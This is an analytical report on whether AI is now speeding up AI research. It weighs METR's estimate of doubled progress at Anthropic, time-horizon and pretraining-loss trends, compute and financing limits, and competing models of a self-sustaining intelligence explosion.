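A rough calculation suggests that the economic loop is too weak to accelerate AI on its own, with people doing all the research, though Cunningham and colleagues note that such acceleration is possible. At Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.45, a 1 percent increase in training compute raises the time horizon by 0.45 percent, so each 1 percent gain in time horizon would have to raise revenue by more than 2.2 percent for the loop to accelerate. If the time horizon grew 3.3-fold in 2025, in line with its long-run trend, revenue rose by only about 1.3 percent for each 1 percent gain.

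That gives the economic loop a strength of about 0.6 (1.3 × 0.45), where 1 is the threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops are added together, so the software loop would need a strength of about 0.4 for the total to reach 1. The 0.6 is probably too high because it is based on the assumptions that all the growth in revenue comes from better AI and that chips are available at an unchanged price.

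In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues also calculate that an explosion would require AI to automate only 13 percent of tasks in every sector of the economy, and that automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because the returns to chip research have diminished much less. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

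Passing 13 percent would not settle whether growth becomes explosive. Close to that threshold, explosive growth might take many decades to develop. The calculation also assumes that the tasks left to people never hold back the rest, although Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They show that AI could overcome the bottlenecks by taking over new tasks quickly enough, so the outcome depends on how fast automation spreads.

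### What slows the economic loop

More revenue can buy more compute only if more chips are available. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in frontier training can keep growing 5-fold a year only if leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips or train for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

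Chips are also getting better at running AI agents, which eases the shortage somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Prices suggest that the supply of compute is already tight. Todd reports that the cost of renting compute, which had usually fallen by around 30 percent a year, rose by 30 percent in four months in early 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 at nearly $700 billion and judges that even this will not buy enough compute to meet demand. In a shortage, one company can get more chips by outbidding another, but the industry as a whole mostly pays higher prices.

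The cost of entry could rise as AI improves. Todd estimates that an H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace an American office worker who costs $50 an hour, companies would have reason to pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip. Small contributors might then struggle to afford even the cheaper kinds of research.

Power and construction cause further delays. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New sites need buildings, permits and large grid connections. Anthropic's suppliers are building 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for it at five sites at once, partly because waiting for one developer to prepare them all would take longer. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, accounts for such limits by including adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive.

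So far, finance seems to limit AI compute less than chips do. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The chip company Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75 percent interest on most of this debt and 8.5 percent on the part without Broadcom's support. Google gives similar support for the data centres.

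Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That seems right for Anthropic, but few companies have grown so fast. Broadcom and Google also profit from selling these chips, so a slump in AI would weaken both the borrower and its guarantors. In June 2026, capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, which would leave them more dependent on lenders and investors.

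The size of the economy sets a harder limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. To keep compute growing 4-fold a year, spending would then have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips delivered 49 percent more compute per dollar each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030 and $52 trillion in 2031, around half of today's world output.

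Unless AI made the whole economy grow much faster, the growth of compute would have to slow within a few years. Compute would still grow, because even constant spending adds new and better chips every year. Any further acceleration would then depend mainly on software.

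## Measured acceleration inside AI companies and on benchmarks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. No other outside study has come as close to observing recursive self-improvement directly, because METR saw data that AI companies usually keep secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

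METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no speed-up to explain. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

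The speed-up looks larger when unreleased Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate from earlier data was about 1.7, and that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. Success on these tasks can overstate how useful a model is. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in one version of SWE-bench. Models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. As with the ECI, gaining twice as many points a year doesn't necessarily mean making twice the progress.

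Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company published a document in August saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The agreement between these figures is only mildly reassuring, because they all come from Anthropic's data.

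### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. At that share, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast if the total speed-up is 1.9-fold, or about 1.3 times as fast using the 1.4-fold estimate.

The public evidence supports the 80 percent figure only indirectly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation. METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs of such contributions.

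According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for crediting AI, including most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

Cotra calculates how much faster people would have to work for AI to have doubled the pace of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each provided half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If algorithms had provided two-thirds, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about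 the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

If research labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows as the square root of labour, so AI would have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. Cotra thinks researchers may now need to be about 10 times as productive to sustain the doubled pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report being about 12 times as productive.

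Cotra's figure depends heavily on the weight given to labour, so the match is less impressive than it looks. If the weight is two-thirds, the initial requirement is only about 3 to 5 times. If it is one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the requirement is 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic made a big change to its training methods later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out in a comment on METR's findings (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to coding agents, which were still weak. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, and the cause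 might be the same.

METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR saw figures for each kind of training and may have checked for such a shift. But its public report does not give the speedup for each stage or AI's contribution to it, so outsiders cannot tell.

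The 80 percent figure is therefore the opinion of well-informed people who have seen the data. It deserves some weight, but it is much weaker evidence than the 1.9-fold speed-up.

### What staff report and what they produce

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it should have made researchers far more productive. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

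Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. The argument assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. Others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI help was worth as much as giving every technical employee four working hours for each real one, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. It calls this very unlikely.

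*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up engineering 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. METR's later finding is well above this range. Either AI helps more than such estimates suggested, or something else caused much of the speed-up at Anthropic.

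Surveys can also measure the wrong kind of gain. A May 2026 survey by METR separates speed (how much less time tasks take) from value (how much more useful work gets done). AI can increase speed much more than value if people give it jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Counting the fixes as four years of output would be misleading if Anthropic would never have spent four years on them.

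METR found in 2025 that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The result is now out of date, because the trial used models from early 2025. By February 2026, METR had data from a second trial suggesting that newer models speed developers up. But developers in that trial held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and some of the keenest AI users did not take part. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. METR concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably too low. Randomised trials are the best protection against mistaken impressions, but they are becoming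 harder to run as developers grow unwilling to work without AI.

Anthropic has also tested its models on research work. In one recurring test, which has a fixed goal and a clear score, a model gets code that trains a small AI model and tries to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

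Tests of judgement show smaller gains. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, the results do not show that the model has better judgement overall.

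### Time horizons

Progress on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, has clearly sped up since 2023. Understanding AI gives the time horizons of several leading models, and the last column shows the doubling times calculated from them.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
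| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Trend lines through many models give similar results. Anthropic says the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about 10-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

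The difficulty of multiplying a time horizon by a given factor also depends on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In the table, the slow growth from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the easier range and the faster growth afterwards was in the harder range, so the real acceleration may be greater than the doubling times suggest.

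The measured growth rate also depends on which models are chosen. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks its own models could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. This is 22-fold growth in the first year and 8-fold in the second, which looks like a slowdown. Fithian's result could explain it, since the first year includes most of the easy stretch.

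Part of the recent speed may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. While that share is small, a company can increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute, but it cannot keep doing so once the share is large.

Time horizons cannot show whether the slowdown has come, because Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours or more had already reached the upper end of METR's tasks. The measure therefore became much less informative during the year that METR studied at Anthropic. METR now also has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to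 measure.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss does not have this upper limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures how well each model predicts code from OpenAI's own codebase before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, another measure of prediction error, fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

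Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a 4-fold change is surprising, because under a scaling law each further fall in loss takes more compute than the last.

The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. If so, the results of two years of ordinary human research arrived at once, together with a large increase in compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

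If that is right, the recent pace should be compared with the average for the whole period. If the fast decline lasted from February to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.19 in the four years after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, or just under 0.05 a year. The recent pace is a little over three times that average. A backlog could explain the faster pace without any help from AI. In that case, loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out.

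The data have other weaknesses. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's test set is small and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024, which could have distorted the earlier trend but would not by itself cause a break in 2026.

Anthropic's record is weaker evidence of acceleration. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in earlier years.

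Neither the ECI nor the MCI shows a matching break in early 2026. Kaplan's explanation of what loss leaves out may help explain why. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI scores a great deal but barely changed loss. Techkoll reports a related hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem. If so, benchmark scores could keep rising while loss stays flat, as they did before 2026, and would not have to rise faster when loss starts to fall.

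### Naam's case against an explosion

The technologist and novelist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI scores bring sharply diminishing practical returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially growing resources. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

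METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. It does not refute Naam, because better AI can make research much faster even if the self-improvement loop needs growing compute and staff to keep going.

Although Cotra and Naam reach different conclusions, Cotra's calculation includes an idea close to Naam's, that researchers need more and more help from AI just to maintain a given pace. They disagree about how quickly that help will grow. Cotra expects AI to speed researchers up more and more as it improves, so the gains could compound extremely fast.

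A 10-fold gain in productivity that only doubles progress suggests steep diminishing returns, which supports Naam's view. But according to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against it. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how far ahead METR's conclusion holds. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

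Counting discoveries could help address Naam's objection that benchmarks are easier than real research. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Such counts measure useful results, but they also rise when more people or computers work on the problems. Faster discovery in mathematics would not show that AI research had sped up equally, because testing a proof does not require an expensive training run.

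### One step or a rising rate

A doubling in speed could be a single step to a new, steady pace, or the speed could still be rising because each better model makes research faster. Only a continuing rise would be a sign of compounding, and a year of data cannot distinguish the two. The table shows three possible courses for an index that used to gain 15 points a year and has just gained 29.

| What happened | Gain after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
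|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump of 5 points, then 24 points a year | 17 | 29 | 53 |
| A step up to 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| Speed rising steadily from 15 to 43 points a year, and onwards | 11 | 29 | 86 |

All three agree after a year, and at six months they differ by only 6 points. Dprkay notes that METR's graph includes two pairs of models that seem to be versions of the same model, yet the models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. With only a few models, differences like this could easily hide the shape of the curve. Dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits METR's data quite well.

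Epoch AI had the same difficulty with public models. Three of its four measures showed that progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This fit implies no further acceleration, but several steadily steepening curves fitted almost as well.

A trend that covers several companies can also steepen when none of them is accelerating. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had. An index of the best models can steepen in the same way when a company that is improving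 faster takes the lead.

Compounding also takes time to appear. If each trip around the loop takes several months, a year contains only two or three.

In the table's example, a single step in speed and a steadily rising speed would differ by 28 points after a second year. Researchers might learn something sooner from other companies. OpenAI also uses coding agents, so its progress should speed up a second time if AI help caused Anthropic's speed-up, but not necessarily if nostalgebraist is right.

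To rule out extra chips as the cause of a second acceleration, researchers would need data on yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency and on the research labour and compute that produced them. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them.

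## Calculations of whether the loop can now sustain itself

The best data on the loop are secret, but researchers can combine published estimates of its links to check whether it could keep accelerating with human labour and compute held fixed. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger. In a paper six weeks later, in October, Tadepalli found that it sustains itself in about half of his simulations.

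### Three links multiplied together

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than 1.

| Link | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research: doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of research effort | about 1 | Both roughly tripled each year |
| Rise in research effort per ECI point | unknown | – |
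| ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.72-fold | about 6.5 | ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute |

(The 2.72 is the number e, which makes the multiplication work. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.)

Since they do not know the middle strength, they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. It would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

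The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16).

With returns to research at 1, research effort has to grow as fast as algorithmic efficiency to keep the percentage rate of progress steady. Suppose algorithms become 10 percent more efficient. This raises the ECI by about 0.6 points. Each point adds 9 percent to research effort, so effort grows by about 5.5 percent instead of the 10 percent needed. Progress therefore slows unless the company adds people or chips.

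### The weakest inputs

The middle link has by far the weakest evidence. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, questions and framing. The 4-fold estimate is also for work with Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead is for a different model, Opus 4.8.

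A 4-fold gain in people's output raises research effort less than 4-fold, because research also needs experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, effort only doubles, and the gain falls to about 4 percent per point.

However, averaging over 16 points could hide a much stronger link today. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, each of those points added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the link to be getting stronger, since better models can do more of the research.

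They also suggest estimating this link from company budgets. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how much research effort would rise with 1 percent more of them. Figures from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) imply that one ECI point is worth running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. A company would therefore have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, or all of it if the 15 percent figure is right.

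No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it was at most 1 percent at the start.

The returns to research are also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows the threshold for other growth rates, with the last link kept at 6.5.

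| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 10% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 | 15% |

Changing only the assumed rate of progress to 10-fold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, reverses the conclusion. The threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent is enough for the loop to sustain itself.

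However, the 10-fold figure does not fit well with a strength of 6.5 for the last link. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and training compute 5-fold, effective compute would grow 50-fold and the ECI should rise by about 25 points a year. The frontier has recently risen by about 14. To match that, the last link's strength would have to be only about 3.6, which raises the threshold again, to 13 percent. With 3-fold efficiency growth and a strength of 6.5, the predicted rise is about 18 points, much closer to the observed 14.

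The figure of 6.5 also depends on the assumption that improving algorithmic efficiency by some percentage raises capability as much as increasing training compute by the same percentage. If many algorithms help only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms could raise capability much less when compute is fixed.

If compute can grow, the test is easier to pass, because the economic loop adds its strength, roughly estimated at 0.6, to that of the software loop. At 9 percent per point, the software loop's strength is about 0.56, so the total would slightly exceed the threshold of 1. Both figures are probably too high, but the total is close enough to 1 that, counting both loops, AI progress might already be accelerating by itself, at least while chips are available.

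### Two conditions at once

Tadepalli treats AI research as a large set of different tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

Efficiency gains alone cannot sustain the loop because the tasks that only people can do limit research output, so the share of those tasks has to keep shrinking. With Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can replace another (σ = 0.61), even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about 6-fold if people had to do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if they had to do a tenth.

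Greater capability alone can't sustain the loop because the number of AI systems doing research stays fixed. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 9,000 never gets more than 10,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks its AI learns to do.

The efficiency condition is the same test as r above 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. The capability calculation is longer:

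1. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days, which is 6.9-fold growth a year.
2. Better software accounts for 46 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.4-fold a year. More compute accounts for the rest.
3. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. From software alone, the human share therefore shrinks about 3.2-fold a year.
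4. This raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research output by about 20-fold a year.

Growth of 20-fold a year in the limit, compared with 2.4-fold in staff, gives capability returns of 3.45.

Both conditions hold with these central values, but the ranges are wide. The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their ranges:

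| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and he says it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

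The efficiency figure combines four estimates and is sensitive to one of them, which counts only algorithmic gains that do not depend on scale and is about a tenth as large as the others. Efficiency returns would be about 1.26 without that estimate and 0.1 with it alone. The capability figure depends heavily on step 3, for which Tadepalli had only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers capability returns to about 1.4.

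A larger problem is that the model omits experiment compute and training compute, although a shortage of either could stop an explosion. Tadepalli gives a growth rate for research inputs that includes experiment compute. Using it would lower efficiency returns to 0.8, even before accounting for the supply of experiments ceasing to grow. His result therefore seems best read as a test of whether AI labour could replace human labour fast enough if experiments were not a constraint.

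### Why the two papers differ

The papers' estimates of returns to research are close, at 1 and 1.07. The papers differ mainly in how they estimate what better AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues use what staff say about their own productivity. Tadepalli uses the length of METR test tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that AI can take over real research tasks of the same length. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so this assumption probably overstates how useful AI is for research.

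Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether growth would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. If AI supplies a tenth of a company's research effort, 10 percent more AI labour adds only about 1 percent to the total, so the loop is weak. Once AI supplies almost all of the effort, the same increase adds nearly 10 percent. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today and still produce accelerating growth later.

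Measuring how much each new model adds to research productivity would help settle the disagreement. If the gain per ECI point rises from one model to the next, the September result will soon be out of date.

### How large an explosion would be

Forethought's 2025 simulations, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimate how far an explosion would go, which neither test can show. They begin when a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and they hold compute fixed from then on. The table shows the main assumptions.

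| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research at the start, with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60 percent of Forethought's simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year. Three years of progress means a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. In about 20 percent of simulations, at least ten years of progress happened within one year. Forethought considers a 30-fold speed-up over a whole year out of reach without a radically new approach to AI.

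The 60 percent result depends less on self-sustaining acceleration than it may seem. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has provided half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one would require six years' worth of software improvement. An immediate and constant 8-fold speed-up would be enough. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require software to improve 20 times as fast as before, so from the median starting point the pace would have to keep rising.

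The median return of 1.2 is largely a judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 and then lower it to 1.2, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. Both adjustments are about threefold, so a modest error in either could move the result across the threshold.

Forethought also sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiment compute at 1. A lower σ could limit even the immediate speed-up. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises against trusting the specific numbers.

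### Acceleration in only some abilities

The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but AI does not have to be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for years while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace.

Tasks whose answers are easy to check are the most likely to accelerate, because AI can practise them and test its own work. These include much of programming and mathematics, and improving algorithms. Managing a project or judging which research direction will matter in five years gives much slower and less certain feedback, and good training data for such work may be scarce.

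The evidence so far is consistent with AI progress accelerating in a few areas, but does not establish that it has. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, though this could also reflect slow adoption.

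Accelerating progress in one area of AI capability could spread to others. For example, an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

### Temporary spurts

Acceleration could also stop because AI improves only some parts of model training. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that require compute in proportion to 1/A₁ and 1/A₂, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂ for training as a whole.

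Suppose two processes each use 50 units of compute and AI can improve only the second. Doubling the efficiency of the second process cuts the total from 100 units to 75, and further doublings cut it to 62.5, 56.25 and 53.1, but the total can never fall below 50. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, overall efficiency would grow faster and faster. The data would look like the start of an explosion until shortly before overall efficiency had doubled, at which point growth would stop.

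A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how good the AI that rewrites it is.

METR saw returns of this kind diminish in a small experiment in which AI agents worked to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain on this task. The agents found the first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more AI researchers currently adds little once they have found the easy improvements. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and better models may find improvements that these agents missed.

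### What the November measurements change

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed came after both papers. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers what the finding implies for a loop with almost the same links. He now thinks AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, and he has also moved, though less, towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

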